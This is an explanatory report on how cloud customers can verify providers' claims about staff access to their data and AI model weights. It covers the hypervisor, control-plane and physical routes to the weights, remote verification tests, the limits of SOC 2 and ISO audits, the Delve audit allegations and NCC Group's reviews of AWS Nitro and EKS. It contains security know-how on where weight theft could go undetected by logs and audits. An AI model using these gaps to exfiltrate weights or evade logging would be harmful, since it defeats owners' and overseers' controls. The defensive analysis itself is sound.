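# How Cloud Customers Check What Provider Staff Can Access

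## What operator-access claims say and why outsiders struggle to check them

In cloud computing, customers rent computers over a network. They pay for processing, storage and network capacity, while the provider owns, houses and runs the machines, which customers rarely see. The largest general providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. A newer group of smaller firms, the GPU clouds, mainly rents out the accelerator chips used to train and run AI models. Both kinds of provider hold material that customers want to keep secret, including medical records, bank data, government files and the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without going through its developer.

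A cloud provider's operators are the employees and contractors who run, maintain and administer its machines and software. Operator access means any way an operator could read or change a customer's data, memory, keys or weights, through software or by hand. Providers commonly tell customers that operators have no such access, or have it rarely and under supervision. To check this, a customer can use auditors' reports, outside reviews of a system's design, signed statements from the hardware, contract terms and the provider's own disclosures. How much any of these can establish depends first on where the customer's data is located.

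### Where an operator could reach the weights

Model weights are usually stored with the provider as encrypted files. Disk encryption protects them if a drive is stolen. It protects them from an operator only if the operator cannot use the key, and many customers keep the key in a service that the provider runs. Customers can instead encrypt the files before upload and keep the key on their own systems. Juels and Oprea write in *New Approaches to Security and Availability for Cloud Data* that this gives strong confidentiality even against a prying provider.

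That works for an archive but not for a model in use, because the computation requires the unencrypted numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from this problem. It says that running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs, and that methods of computing on encrypted data were not yet mature enough for models of this size. The decrypted weights are therefore in memory at some point, usually first on the physical server, or host, and then on the accelerators attached to it.

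On most hosts, provider software called a hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines and keeps customers apart. The hypervisor assigns memory to each virtual machine and, on ordinary hardware, can read that memory. An operator with administrator rights on the host can read it too. Some processors can protect a virtual machine's memory from the host and sign a statement, called an attestation, that lets the customer check this protection. A customer who rents a whole server may have no provider hypervisor on it, but the other routes of access remain.

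Operators may be able to reach customer data through the control plane, the set of administrative systems that create, move, configure and delete customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even when operators cannot log in to a virtual machine, the control plane may let them duplicate it or change its security settings. An operator who copies a disk and attaches the copy to another machine does not need to touch the original. Some providers also install small management programs inside the customer's virtual machine, which gives operators another way in.

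Each server also has a remote-management controller, a small separate computer on its circuit board that runs below the host's main software. Staff use it to restart the server, watch its console or load new firmware when the main system is down. Whoever controls it can often start the server with different software. The last layer is the building, where a technician can pull a drive or attach a device.

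The *Frequently Asked Questions* for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for customers in the European Union, states that AWS runs the building, the hardware, the hypervisor and the host operating system, while the customer secures the applications on top. Customers therefore control their own virtual machines almost completely but cannot see the layers where operators work.

### Claims about design, conduct and staff

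A provider that says its operators have no access may mean that no mechanism for access exists. AWS says its Nitro server platform has "no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to a host or read a customer's memory. This claim is about how the machine is built, so it covers all staff, and a single overlooked route would disprove it. Evidence for the claim would have to include the architecture, the source code and a list of every administrative command and what it can return. An examiner would also need to show that the servers in the data centre run the software that the reviewers read.

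A claim about conduct is weaker, because the provider denies only that anybody used its access and concedes, or leaves open, that access is possible. In August 2025 The Guardian published allegations that an Israeli military unit had used Azure for mass surveillance, including storing civilians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft began a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Blocks Some Azure and AI Services for Israel’s Defense Ministry*, Smith added that Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content during the review and had worked from its own business records, such as financial statements and internal emails.

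Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. Here "could not" may mean that Microsoft had promised not to access the information, so the statement leaves open whether Azure's systems would have let an engineer in. To confirm the statement, an outsider would need a record of every access to the ministry's accounts during the review, from a logging system that staff could not bypass or edit.

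Other claims concern who has access. AWS states that only its employees who live in the EU control day-to-day operations of the European Sovereign Cloud, including data-centre access and technical support, and that it is moving towards employing only EU citizens in these roles. Supporting evidence would include employment and residence records, a list of accounts with rights on the systems, and a test that nobody else's credentials work. Even complete staff records, though, would identify only the people operating the systems, not those they consult. In its *Design approach*, AWS plans for its sovereign-cloud teams to consult specialists elsewhere in the world who do not qualify as sovereign-cloud staff, under policies it promises to design carefully and monitor.

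A case at the US Defense Department showed how much such consultation can hide. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had met this rule by using "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances whom staffing companies hired to take direction from engineers abroad. An engineer, in some cases in China, described a job, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the federal cloud with little review. "We really can't tell" whether the commands are malicious, one escort said. A roster of people with access would have listed the escorts and satisfied the rule. Microsoft then changed the arrangement and, as Windows Central reported, made another claim about its staff, that no China-based engineering teams were assisting with the department's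 cloud.

Providers tend to present these claims together. On a single page about the European Sovereign Cloud, AWS states that operators have no technical means of accessing customer data in several of its services, that EU residents run the cloud, and that since 2020 it has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government. The last claim is about conduct, so a customer who fully accepts it still doesn't learn what an engineer is able to read.

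### Why reading is hard to detect

Copying a file doesn't change it. If an operator copies a model's weights, the model still loads, gives the same answers and costs the same to run, so the customer has no change to detect.

Tampering is easier for customers to detect than unauthorised reading. *Enabling Security in Cloud Storage SLAs with CloudProof* (Popa, Lorch and colleagues, 2016) describes a storage system whose customers can detect, and prove to a third party, that a provider has altered their data, broken the order of writes or served an out-of-date version. Each of these violations changes what the customer gets back. The system does not detect unauthorised reading, and could hardly do so, because reading data does not change what the customer gets back.

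When provider staff read customer data, any trace they leave is an entry in a log that the provider runs. After the escort affair, the Pentagon began to require records that identify the escort, the engineer, the engineer's country of origin and the commands executed, but ProPublica reported that the cloud providers themselves must maintain these records. In *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, Microsoft promised a feature under which staff resident in Europe approve and monitor all remote access by its engineers to systems that hold European customers' data, with each session recorded in a tamper-evident ledger. Such a ledger can show that someone later edited an entry, but not that someone gained access by a route that never produced one. A customer who receives an empty log therefore cannot tell whether there was no access or the access was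 not recorded.

### What a customer can test from outside

A customer who distrusts a cloud provider can still test some properties of its cloud. From 2007 to 2012, researchers associated with RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, developed a series of such tests. In most of them, the customer sends a challenge that the provider can answer correctly, or in time, only if its system is in the promised state.

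A customer who wants to check that a provider still has a complete file could keep a hash of the file, a short fingerprint, and ask the provider for the same value. But a dishonest provider could store the hash and delete the file, and an honest one would have to process the whole file at every check. Spot checks of random blocks take less work, but they are likely to miss small damage. If one block in a million has gone bad, ten random checks will find it about once in 100,000 attempts.

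Juels and Oprea explain the remedy, which is to add redundancy before upload. In their example an error-correcting code enlarges the file by a tenth and can repair it as long as no more than a tenth of the blocks are bad. The provider can now lose data for good only by ruining more than 10% of the blocks, and ten random checks catch that with a probability of at least

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

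Fifty checks raise the figure above 99%. The customer attaches a keyed checksum to each block, so they have to remember only one secret key.

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2013), first presented in 2007, describes a proof of retrievability that hides random check blocks, called "sentinels", in an encrypted file, where the provider cannot tell them from data. If the provider has corrupted a fifth of the file, each sentinel the customer requests has a one-in-five chance of revealing the corruption, and a few hundred requests make detection practically certain. The test establishes that the provider has the file, but the provider would still pass if an operator had read the file and taken a copy.

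Customers can extend the method to physical facts by timing the provider's answers. Suppose a provider promises to spread a file over *c* hard drives so that it survives some drive failures. The customer asks for *n* blocks at random positions. If a drive takes an average time µ to locate each block, *d* drives need about µ*n*/*d*, so a provider using too few drives answers late. With 300 blocks at 6 milliseconds each, three drives take 0.6 seconds and a single drive takes 1.8. Juels and Oprea describe a working version, RAFT, which also has to allow for variation in drives and network delay.

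*Hourglass Schemes*, a 2012 paper by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, comes closest to the subject of confidentiality. It describes how a provider that holds the encryption keys could prove that it stores a customer's files encrypted. Because encryption is fast, a dishonest provider could keep the readable file and encrypt only the blocks the customer asks for. To expose this, the provider is required to store the encrypted file after a further transformation that is quick to undo but slow to redo piecemeal. In one version, every 4-kilobyte block of the stored file consists of 512 fragments from widely separated parts of the encrypted file. An honest server answers a challenge by reading one block, while a server that kept only the readable file must read from up to 512 places on disk and encrypt what it finds. In trials on Amazon's cloud, with two challenges at a time, the honest server took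 about 0.05 seconds. The cheating server took 8.4 seconds for a 2-gigabyte file and 30 seconds for a 4-gigabyte one.

A provider can store a readable copy beside the transformed file it keeps for the tests. The researchers concede that their schemes "cannot guarantee ciphertext-only storage" and rely instead on making cheating expensive. They calculate that, for an 8-gigabyte file, a provider that keeps all of the readable text and answers 99% of challenges must store 89% more data. Recovering the readable text when it is needed costs about 1/270 as much as storing the extra copy for a month, so a provider that only wants to save money has no reason to cheat. An operator who wants one particular set of weights is not trying to save money and does not pay the storage bill. Such an operator could also use the provider's key to decrypt the file, copy it elsewhere and delete the readable version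 before the next challenge.

Customers who pay for exclusive use of a server want to know that they have it. NASA and Amazon once spent seven months negotiating a contract because they disagreed over NASA's right to inspect hardware. *HomeAlone*, a 2011 paper by Zhang, Juels and colleagues, describes a way to detect other customers' virtual machines using the processor's cache, a small fast memory that virtual machines on the same server share. The customer's own virtual machines avoid a randomly chosen sixteenth of the cache. One of them fills that region with data, waits 30 milliseconds and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow reading suggests that something else has pushed the data out. With 25 such trials and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught another customer's virtual machine running a one-core workload in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the program, but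 caught an idle Linux virtual machine in only about 15%.

The hypervisor also uses the cache, so Zhang and colleagues had to make their detector discount the hypervisor's normal activity as background noise. An operator who reads memory through the hypervisor works in that same layer. The researchers also assumed that the provider was neutral towards the customer, and noted in a footnote that a provider intent on taking data "can simply exfiltrate data via the hypervisor".

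A customer's challenge can expose cheating when the cheating leaves the provider without something it needs, delays its answer or disturbs hardware the customer is also using. Staff can read data without causing any of these effects, and a provider that knows a secret can always act as if it does not. Juels and Oprea, whose methods assume a provider that cuts corners to save money rather than a malicious one, called confidentiality "a major open problem". They found a similar problem in proving where data is stored, and expected any solution to need trusted hardware because it is so hard to show that no second copy exists elsewhere.

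### Four questions for any piece of evidence

Customers who cannot test for themselves whether a provider's staff can read their data must rely on someone else's evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that a provider's restrictions on its operators can be difficult for outsiders to verify, and they cite a third party's review of Nitro. Such evidence is easier to judge when customers know who produced it, who paid for it, whether the examiner looked at a document, a design or a running machine, and whether the findings cover the machine in use today.

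The escort affair shows what can go wrong with the first two. Microsoft wrote the security plan it gave the Defense Department in 2025, and ProPublica found no mention in it of China-based operations or foreign engineers. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escort programme, but top Pentagon officials said they had been unaware of it until the press reported it. Microsoft also paid an outside firm, Kratos, to assess its compliance with FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Microsoft said it had told Kratos about the engineers, but FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, found no evidence of that in Microsoft's official filing. Companies normally pay their own assessors, and payment does not make the findings false, but an assessor still depends on the company to disclose what there is to assess.

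Who wrote the criteria can matter even when a third party does the checking. For its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS has engaged an outside auditor to check the company against a framework that AWS wrote. The audit may reveal a breach of those criteria, but if they omit a route to customer data, AWS can pass every control while that route stays open.

A security plan records what a provider intends. Someone reviewing the design can say what the system would permit if the provider built it as described, but only measuring a running server shows what software it has loaded. Both reviews and measurements go out of date as providers patch hypervisors and firmware, so a review of last year's design covers this year's server only if someone has checked what changed in between.

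## SOC 2 and ISO reports

Customers who ask a cloud provider for outside evidence about its staff usually receive a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The provider hires and pays an accounting firm, called the service auditor, to check the measures (controls) it uses to protect the systems and data it handles for others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the standards for these examinations, and a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) must sign the report.

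There is no "SOC 2 certification", although companies often advertise one. Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that a SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Pawlicki added that examinations differ too much for one badge to mean the same thing at every company. Customers have to read the report to learn anything about operators.

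### How the examination works

The provider's management first writes a description of its system, covering the services, infrastructure, software, people, data, procedures and system boundaries. Management also signs an assertion, a short statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The auditor then examines both.

Management then chooses which criteria to apply. The AICPA sorts them into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report can cover any combination. Security matters most for operator access, because its criteria deal with who can log in, enter the building or change the software. Confidentiality adds requirements for information the provider has promised to keep secret.

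The criteria are broad, and each provider writes its own controls to meet them. One provider might write that its hosts accept no interactive logins, while another might write that a manager approves each engineer's access to hosts. Both controls could satisfy the same criterion, although the second lets approved engineers access hosts. The auditor considers whether each control suits the criterion and then tests the control as written.

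Auditors can ask staff how a control works, watch them perform it, inspect records and settings, or repeat the control themselves. Asking is the weakest method. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide from KPMG, an accounting firm that sells these examinations, advises readers to challenge reports that rely heavily on asking staff.

When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception, such as two of 25 departing employees keeping their accounts too long. The auditor then decides whether the provider still met the criteria "in all material respects". If so, the opinion is unqualified, or clean. If not, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, in serious cases, gives an adverse one. A customer who reads only the opinion can therefore miss an exception about staff access.

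A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time, and it lists the auditor's tests and results. Google Cloud's *SOC 2*, a public guide to its reports, says the company issues only Type 2 reports. Each core report covers twelve months, and a new one appears every quarter, about two months after its period ends.

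Providers issue bridge letters to summarise any important changes or problems since the end of the period a report covers. For example, if a report ended on 31 October, Google Cloud issues a letter in early January covering November and December. Google's management writes these letters, not the auditor, so customers have only the provider's own account of the latest months.

### What METR's auditor vouched for

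Few complete SOC 2 reports are public, but METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, has put one of its own online. METR runs its platform for testing AI models largely on AWS, so its *System and Organization Controls Report* also shows how little of the underlying cloud a customer's report may cover.

METR's report is a Type 1 report on the security category as of 1 August 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed it in December 2025. In the auditor's opinion, METR's description fairly presents the platform as designed and implemented on 1 August. The auditor also found that the controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would keep its security commitments, provided that the controls operated effectively and AWS did what METR assumed it would do.

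The auditor did not test either condition. One of the controls METR lists is a quarterly review of who has access to its systems. The auditor vouches that such a review is a suitable way to limit access, but not that METR carried it out each quarter. The section that would contain test results in a Type 2 report lists only the controls.

The auditor also excluded AWS's services from the examination, which accountants call a carve-out. In a carve-out, the company names its supplier and lists the kinds of controls it expects the supplier to have, but the auditor does not evaluate them. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier's controls as well. METR lists two controls it expects of AWS, guarding its data centres and destroying old hardware. METR lists none for AWS's hypervisor, control plane or engineers' logins.

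METR's report describes many controls on administrator access, but they apply to METR's own staff of about 30, not to AWS's operators. This matters to AI developers that share secrets with METR, which can include the performance or even the existence of unreleased models. To learn how AWS restricts its operators, a developer would need AWS's own SOC 2 report, which METR says its management reviews every year.

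Carve-outs can be layered. An AI company's report may exclude the GPU cloud that runs its model, and the GPU cloud's report may exclude the firm that owns the building. Each report can be accurate while none covers the technician who can open the server. A customer has to collect a report for every layer and check that each supplier actually has the controls that the company relying on it expects.

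A report can also list controls that the customer is expected to operate, called complementary user entity controls. METR lists none as necessary, but a cloud provider may assume that customers manage their own accounts, turn on certain encryption settings and review their logs. If a customer doesn't do these things, the auditor's conclusion may not hold for that customer.

Outsiders often cannot read these reports. Insight Assurance restricted the use of its report to METR, METR's current and prospective users, certain business partners and regulators, and other accountants who serve them. These readers must also know enough to interpret the report. Google Cloud supplies its reports to customers on request. People who use an AI company's product may therefore have no access to the report on the cloud that stores the company's model weights.

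### Reading a provider's report for operator access

The first thing to check is the report's scope. Google Cloud publishes a list of the services its SOC 2 reports cover, including Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines. It issues separate reports for a few products, including Bare Metal Solution, which rents out whole servers. The list has no separate entry for TPUs, Google's own AI accelerators, so a customer who rents them would need to ask which entry includes them. KPMG also recommends checking that the report covers the locations the customer uses. A data centre that has been open for less than a year cannot yet have a twelve-month record.

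Google's list also includes Access Transparency, a service that gives customers logs of what Google's administrators do with their content. Its inclusion means that the audit covered controls around the service, but it does not show that the logs are complete.

The security criteria have numbers beginning with CC, for "common criteria". These are the most useful ones for a question about operators:

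| Criterion | Subject | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Technical limits on access | Whether operators can log in to hosts, the hypervisor or the control plane, and who can use the encryption keys |
| CC6.2 and CC6.3 | Granting, reviewing and removing access | Who approves operator access, how long it lasts and how soon departing staff lose it |
| CC6.4 | Physical access | Who can enter the data halls, and whether another company controls the building |
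| CC6.5 | Disposal of equipment | What happens to drives that held customer data |
| CC7.2 | Monitoring | Which staff actions produce a log, who reads it and whether operators can alter it |
| CC8.1 | Changes to systems | Whether one person can change the hypervisor, firmware or management tools alone |

Change management affects staff access as well as software quality. An engineer who cannot log in to a host may still be able to change the software that runs on it, and could add a way in. METR requires someone other than the author to approve each change, which is then permanently recorded in its version-control system. A cloud provider would need a similar rule for its hypervisor, its firmware and the tools its staff use in emergencies.

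A rule that limits what engineers can do has to stay in force for the whole audit period. KPMG gives the example of a setting that stops engineers from changing protected code without the required checks. An auditor who looks at the setting once can confirm only that it was on at that time. Engineers can switch it off and on again, so a more careful auditor also looks for monitoring that would have caught this during the rest of the period.

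A customer should next compare the controls with the provider's sales claims. An auditor tests a claim such as "our staff cannot read your data" only if the provider has turned it into a control. A much more common control is "the company restricts administrative access to authorised personnel", which appears in nearly the same words in METR's report. An authorised engineer who opens a customer's files to fix a fault complies with that control. A provider can therefore receive a clean opinion while its engineers read customer data every day, as long as they follow the company's procedure.

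A SOC 2 report supports the stronger claim, that access is impossible, only if the provider has written a control such as "no administrative interface returns the contents of customer memory" and the auditor has tested it. A customer can search the report for such controls. If there are none, the claim rests on something other than the report.

The wording of each test matters too. If the auditor "inspected a sample of access approvals" and found no exceptions, that is good evidence that someone recorded an approval in each sampled case. It does not establish that the approver had a good reason, that the engineer did only what the approval allowed, or that the system would have blocked an engineer without approval.

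The source of the auditor's sample also matters. If the auditor samples from a list of approvals, every case will have an approval. To find engineers who logged in without approval, the auditor has to sample from login records and check each login for a matching approval. A report's short description of the test may not show which source the auditor used, so the customer should ask.

### What sampling can find

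Large providers may record many thousands of staff logins a year, far more than an auditor can examine one by one. Suppose that a fraction *p* of them broke the rules and the auditor examines *n* at random. Each login in the sample has a probability of 1 − *p* of being proper, so the probability that all of them are proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

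If an auditor samples 25 logins, for example, the chance of finding at least one that broke the rules is about 22% if 1% of all logins did, 72% if 5% did and 93% if 10% did. To have a 95% chance of finding a violation when 1% of logins broke the rules, the auditor would need to examine 299. If none of the 25 sampled logins broke the rules, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the overall violation rate is below about 11%.

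Checking a sample of logins may be enough to show that staff usually follow a procedure, which is what the auditor wants to know. But one improper login can be enough to steal model weights. If there was one theft among 10,000 recorded logins, a random sample of 25 would have a 1 in 400 chance of including it. Even if it did, the auditor might not recognise the theft, because an engineer who copied weights while working on a genuine repair could have a valid approval on file.

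The formula also works only if the list of logins is complete, because a sample of any size can't include access that nobody recorded. Auditors can look for gaps by comparing separate records, such as door-badge data and repair orders, but they can find only access that left some trace.

### ISO certificates and Germany's C5

Many providers also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security management. The standard sets out how a company should identify its security risks, choose controls, check that they work and correct what fails. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The certificate states that the company's management system meets the standard within a defined scope. It does not list the auditor's tests or results, so a customer cannot tell from it how the auditor examined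 operator access.

The Statement of Applicability is more informative. In it, the provider lists the controls it has chosen and why, states whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any control in the standard's annex. The annex to the 2022 edition has 93 controls, including ones on privileged access and logging. A customer who obtains the statement can see whether the provider claims to have these controls, but usually not how they work or how often they have failed.

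Two further standards adapt this approach to the cloud. ISO/IEC 27017 gives cloud-specific guidance, and its 2015 edition adds seven controls on subjects such as separating customers' virtual machines and administrators' procedures. ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data that a public cloud provider processes for its customers. It is more relevant to a hospital storing patient records than to an AI developer storing model weights, which are not usually treated as personal data.

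Germany's Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, or C5, resembles SOC 2 more closely, because an auditor examines the provider's controls and issues a Type 1 or Type 2 report. The Federal Office for Information Security wrote the criteria specifically for cloud services. The 2020 edition also requires providers to disclose facts that a customer needs to judge the service, including where they process data, which country's law applies and how they handle requests from government agencies.

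The 2020 edition of C5 also requires a provider to inform customers when its staff read or change their unencrypted data without prior consent, unless the contract rules out such notices. An additional criterion, for customers with greater security needs, requires consent beforehand. An auditor who tests these controls addresses the customer's question about staff access much more directly than one who checks that access was "authorised".

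### The Delve allegations

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In 2026, a dispute about Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, cast doubt on that assumption for one part of the market.

In March, deepdelver (2026), an anonymous writer who works for one of Delve's customers, accused the company in *Delve* of writing auditors' conclusions itself and sending them to audit firms that signed without checking. The accusation relied on a spreadsheet that became public in December 2025 and linked to draft reports for hundreds of customers. Of 575 files, deepdelver counted 494 as SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. These figures do not measure how similar the whole reports were.

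Shared wording is weak evidence, because companies that buy the same software may adopt the same controls, but the auditors' results are harder to explain. The leak contained 259 Type 2 drafts, and deepdelver found that they all gave the same reasons why the auditor could not test four of the controls. According to the drafts, none of the companies had had a security incident, made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer during the period.

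If each of the 259 companies had only a 2% chance of losing a customer in the period, independently of the others, the chance that none of them lost one would be about 0.5%. Some drafts also contained the auditor's test results and final opinion before the audited company had supplied a description of its system.

The leaked drafts were also of little use for learning about cloud operators. According to deepdelver, the passages about a customer's cloud supplier differed only in the supplier's name. They made the same assumptions about AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, although the three companies run different systems.

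Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that it only supplies drafts and templates, and that overlap is expected when companies adopt a standard set of controls. This would explain identical lists of controls, but it would explain identical results only if the auditors replaced the draft text after doing their own tests. When deepdelver compared one company's draft with its final report, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature, and deepdelver wrote that other companies' reports matched in the same way.

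Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later took a more apologetic line in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, conceding that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits and stopped all automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also maintained that the posts contained fabricated claims and that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal data. But Kaushik described the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own, which makes it hard to dismiss the drafts as forgeries. Whether auditors did real work on the final reports remains in dispute.

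In April, The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve, a move that one of the founders described as "parting ways". *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, warned that companies that had relied on the reports might be liable if the reports were flawed.

A month before deepdelver's post, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, on reports from high-volume providers: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". The article described software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and pass their customers to small audit firms, some with staff overseas.

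An auditor's commercial ties to a vendor can weaken its independence even when nobody fabricates anything. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists auditors who get much of their work from one vendor, vendors that set the deadline, and packages in which the vendor sets the audit fee. According to deepdelver, Delve first asked deepdelver's company for $15,000 for SOC 2 and finally charged $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test together. An auditor in such a deal has little money for testing and a strong reason to keep the vendor happy.

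The AICPA's main response came through peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (May 2026), the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. Reviewers who see signs of trouble may compare about five engagements from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably find that the work did not conform to professional standards. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (May 2026) also treats the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. None of the Journal's articles on the subject names Delve.

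A customer of a small GPU cloud can use the reviewers' method by asking for the audit firm's latest peer-review result and, where possible, comparing the report with another from the same firm. The report's description of the provider should also match what the customer already knows, such as which data centres the provider uses and whether it rents out whole servers or virtual machines. A description that would fit any software company suggests that the auditor learned little about this one.

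The Delve case is much weaker evidence about hyperscalers. The leaked drafts belonged to Delve's customers, and the large clouds appeared in them as suppliers. Google Cloud names Ernst & Young and Coalfire as its auditors, and deepdelver accuses neither. Pawlicki, whose institute has an interest in the reputation of SOC 2, says that most reports come from credible firms that do the work properly. The more likely problem with a hyperscaler's report, then, is that an honest auditor tests every control and finds that engineers had approval to read the data.

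## Architecture reviews that providers commission

An architecture review, unlike a SOC 2 examination, directly assesses the provider's claims about staff access. The provider writes down what it says its system makes impossible and pays an outside security firm to judge whether the design supports each claim. A prominent example is the review of the Nitro System, the hardware and software underlying the virtual machines that AWS rents out through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2).

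### NCC Group's review of the Nitro System

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, at the end of 2022. *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the Spanish edition of the consultants' report, describes a system with three main parts. Nitro cards are AWS-designed devices that handle storage and networking and control the server separately from its main processor. A security chip protects the server's firmware and helps it start safely. The third part is the Nitro hypervisor, which AWS has deliberately kept small.

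AWS operators manage the hosts through administrative APIs, which are defined sets of commands that the system accepts. AWS made seven claims about the hosts and these APIs, and NCC recorded how the design is meant to support each claim.

| AWS's claim | How the design is meant to support it |
|---|---|
| 1. No employee can log in to the host | The host offers no command line, and there is no way to add one, even in an emergency |
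| 2. No administrative API can access customer content on the host | No command reads content, moves it somewhere readable or weakens its protection |
| 3. No employee can access content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network disks | AWS encrypts this storage, and the APIs offer no way to read it |
| 4. No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network | Employees cannot obtain the keys or turn off the encryption |
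| 5. Using the APIs always requires authentication and authorisation | Operators need short-lived tokens, and quotas limit how many machines they can affect in a given period |
| 6. The system always logs use of the APIs | Every request goes to a dedicated log, which AWS monitors constantly |
| 7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code directly | Checks on the software begin when the hardware is made |

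NCC concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. It also concluded that operators can interact with the hosts only through the APIs, and that no other employees can use those APIs. By this account, a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure.

The consultants reached these conclusions mainly through several weeks of interviews with some of the most senior engineers who had built Nitro, including the lead engineer. They also looked at material on shared screens and read five internal documents, which covered the controls on operators, the early security design, the keys that let EC2's components trust one another, the operators' tokens and how new software is deployed. AWS kept the documents on its own system, and nobody made copies.

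### What the consultants did not examine

NCC did not evaluate the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or their software, although several of the claims depend on these components. For example, NCC could check that none of the commands AWS described is meant to return customer content. But a programming error might still make one of them return part of a customer's memory, and someone would have to read or test the software to find that error.

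NCC also excluded the wider EC2 control plane, which is another possible route to customer data. The review didn't cover the buildings or their physical security, so it provides little information about what a technician could access by opening a server.

NCC did no hands-on testing. Redford and Kuan write that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the implementation matches the design. Their finding on claim 2, that no such functionality exists, therefore applies only to the design AWS showed them.

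They base their conclusions partly on motives, arguing that AWS employees have no reason to want access to customer data and that the incentives of everyone who can change Nitro's software discourage tampering. This is plausible for most engineers most of the time, but it offers little reassurance to an AI developer worried about an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened.

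The claims also leave out some things customers may care about. Claim 3 covers encrypted network disks, but customers can still choose unencrypted ones. None of the seven claims mentions GPUs or other AI accelerators. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS said no employee could access data that customers send to a GPU or accelerator on a Nitro-based machine. That data would include model weights. AWS made the statement a year after NCC's review, so the review is not direct evidence for it.

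### Later reviews of EKS and Hyperdisk

In 2025 AWS hired NCC again, this time to review Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. With EKS, customers' applications run on worker machines, while AWS operates separate machines that manage the cluster.

Over six calendar weeks, Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, assessed eight claims:

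1. AWS staff cannot open an interactive session on the managing machines.
2. They cannot read or change customer content there.
3. Their administrative APIs cannot access customer content on the worker machines.
4. Any change to these APIs needs review and approval by more than one person.
5. Staff cannot read customer content in backups of the cluster's database, or obtain the keys to the database.
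6. Staff can interact with the cluster only through these APIs, and customers who turn on audit logs can see what staff do.
7. Using the APIs requires authentication and authorisation, and AWS logs what operators do.
8. The managing machines run only tested software from a trusted deployment system.

NCC marked all eight "Confirmed". It again worked from interviews and documents and did not test the system, though it asked for some specific evidence, including evidence that operators have access only while on call.

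NCC confirmed the third claim because AWS has an allow-list, which restricts operators to approved commands and arguments. But the review excluded the code that enforces the list and the specific commands on it, which weakens the claim. If the list included a diagnostic command that could print any file, operators might be able to read customer content even if the architecture matched AWS's description.

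NCC also left out machine service accounts, which are credentials for programs rather than people, and did not examine who can obtain them. An engineer who obtained one might have access that NCC did not consider. On the sixth claim, NCC's written analysis covers how operators reach the cluster but not whether customers can see every action in their logs.

All of these claims cover only what AWS defines as customer content. That includes customers' software and data, but not the names, tags and permissions attached to them. Operators can see some of this information when they fix faults. If an AI developer named a cluster after an unreleased model, the claims would not cover the name. AWS advises customers not to put confidential information in these fields.

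The report describes the goal as a boundary that operators "cannot cross unilaterally". Several employees acting together could, in principle, approve a change that gave an API new powers. Requiring their agreement makes theft harder, but it protects data less well than having no mechanism for staff access at all.

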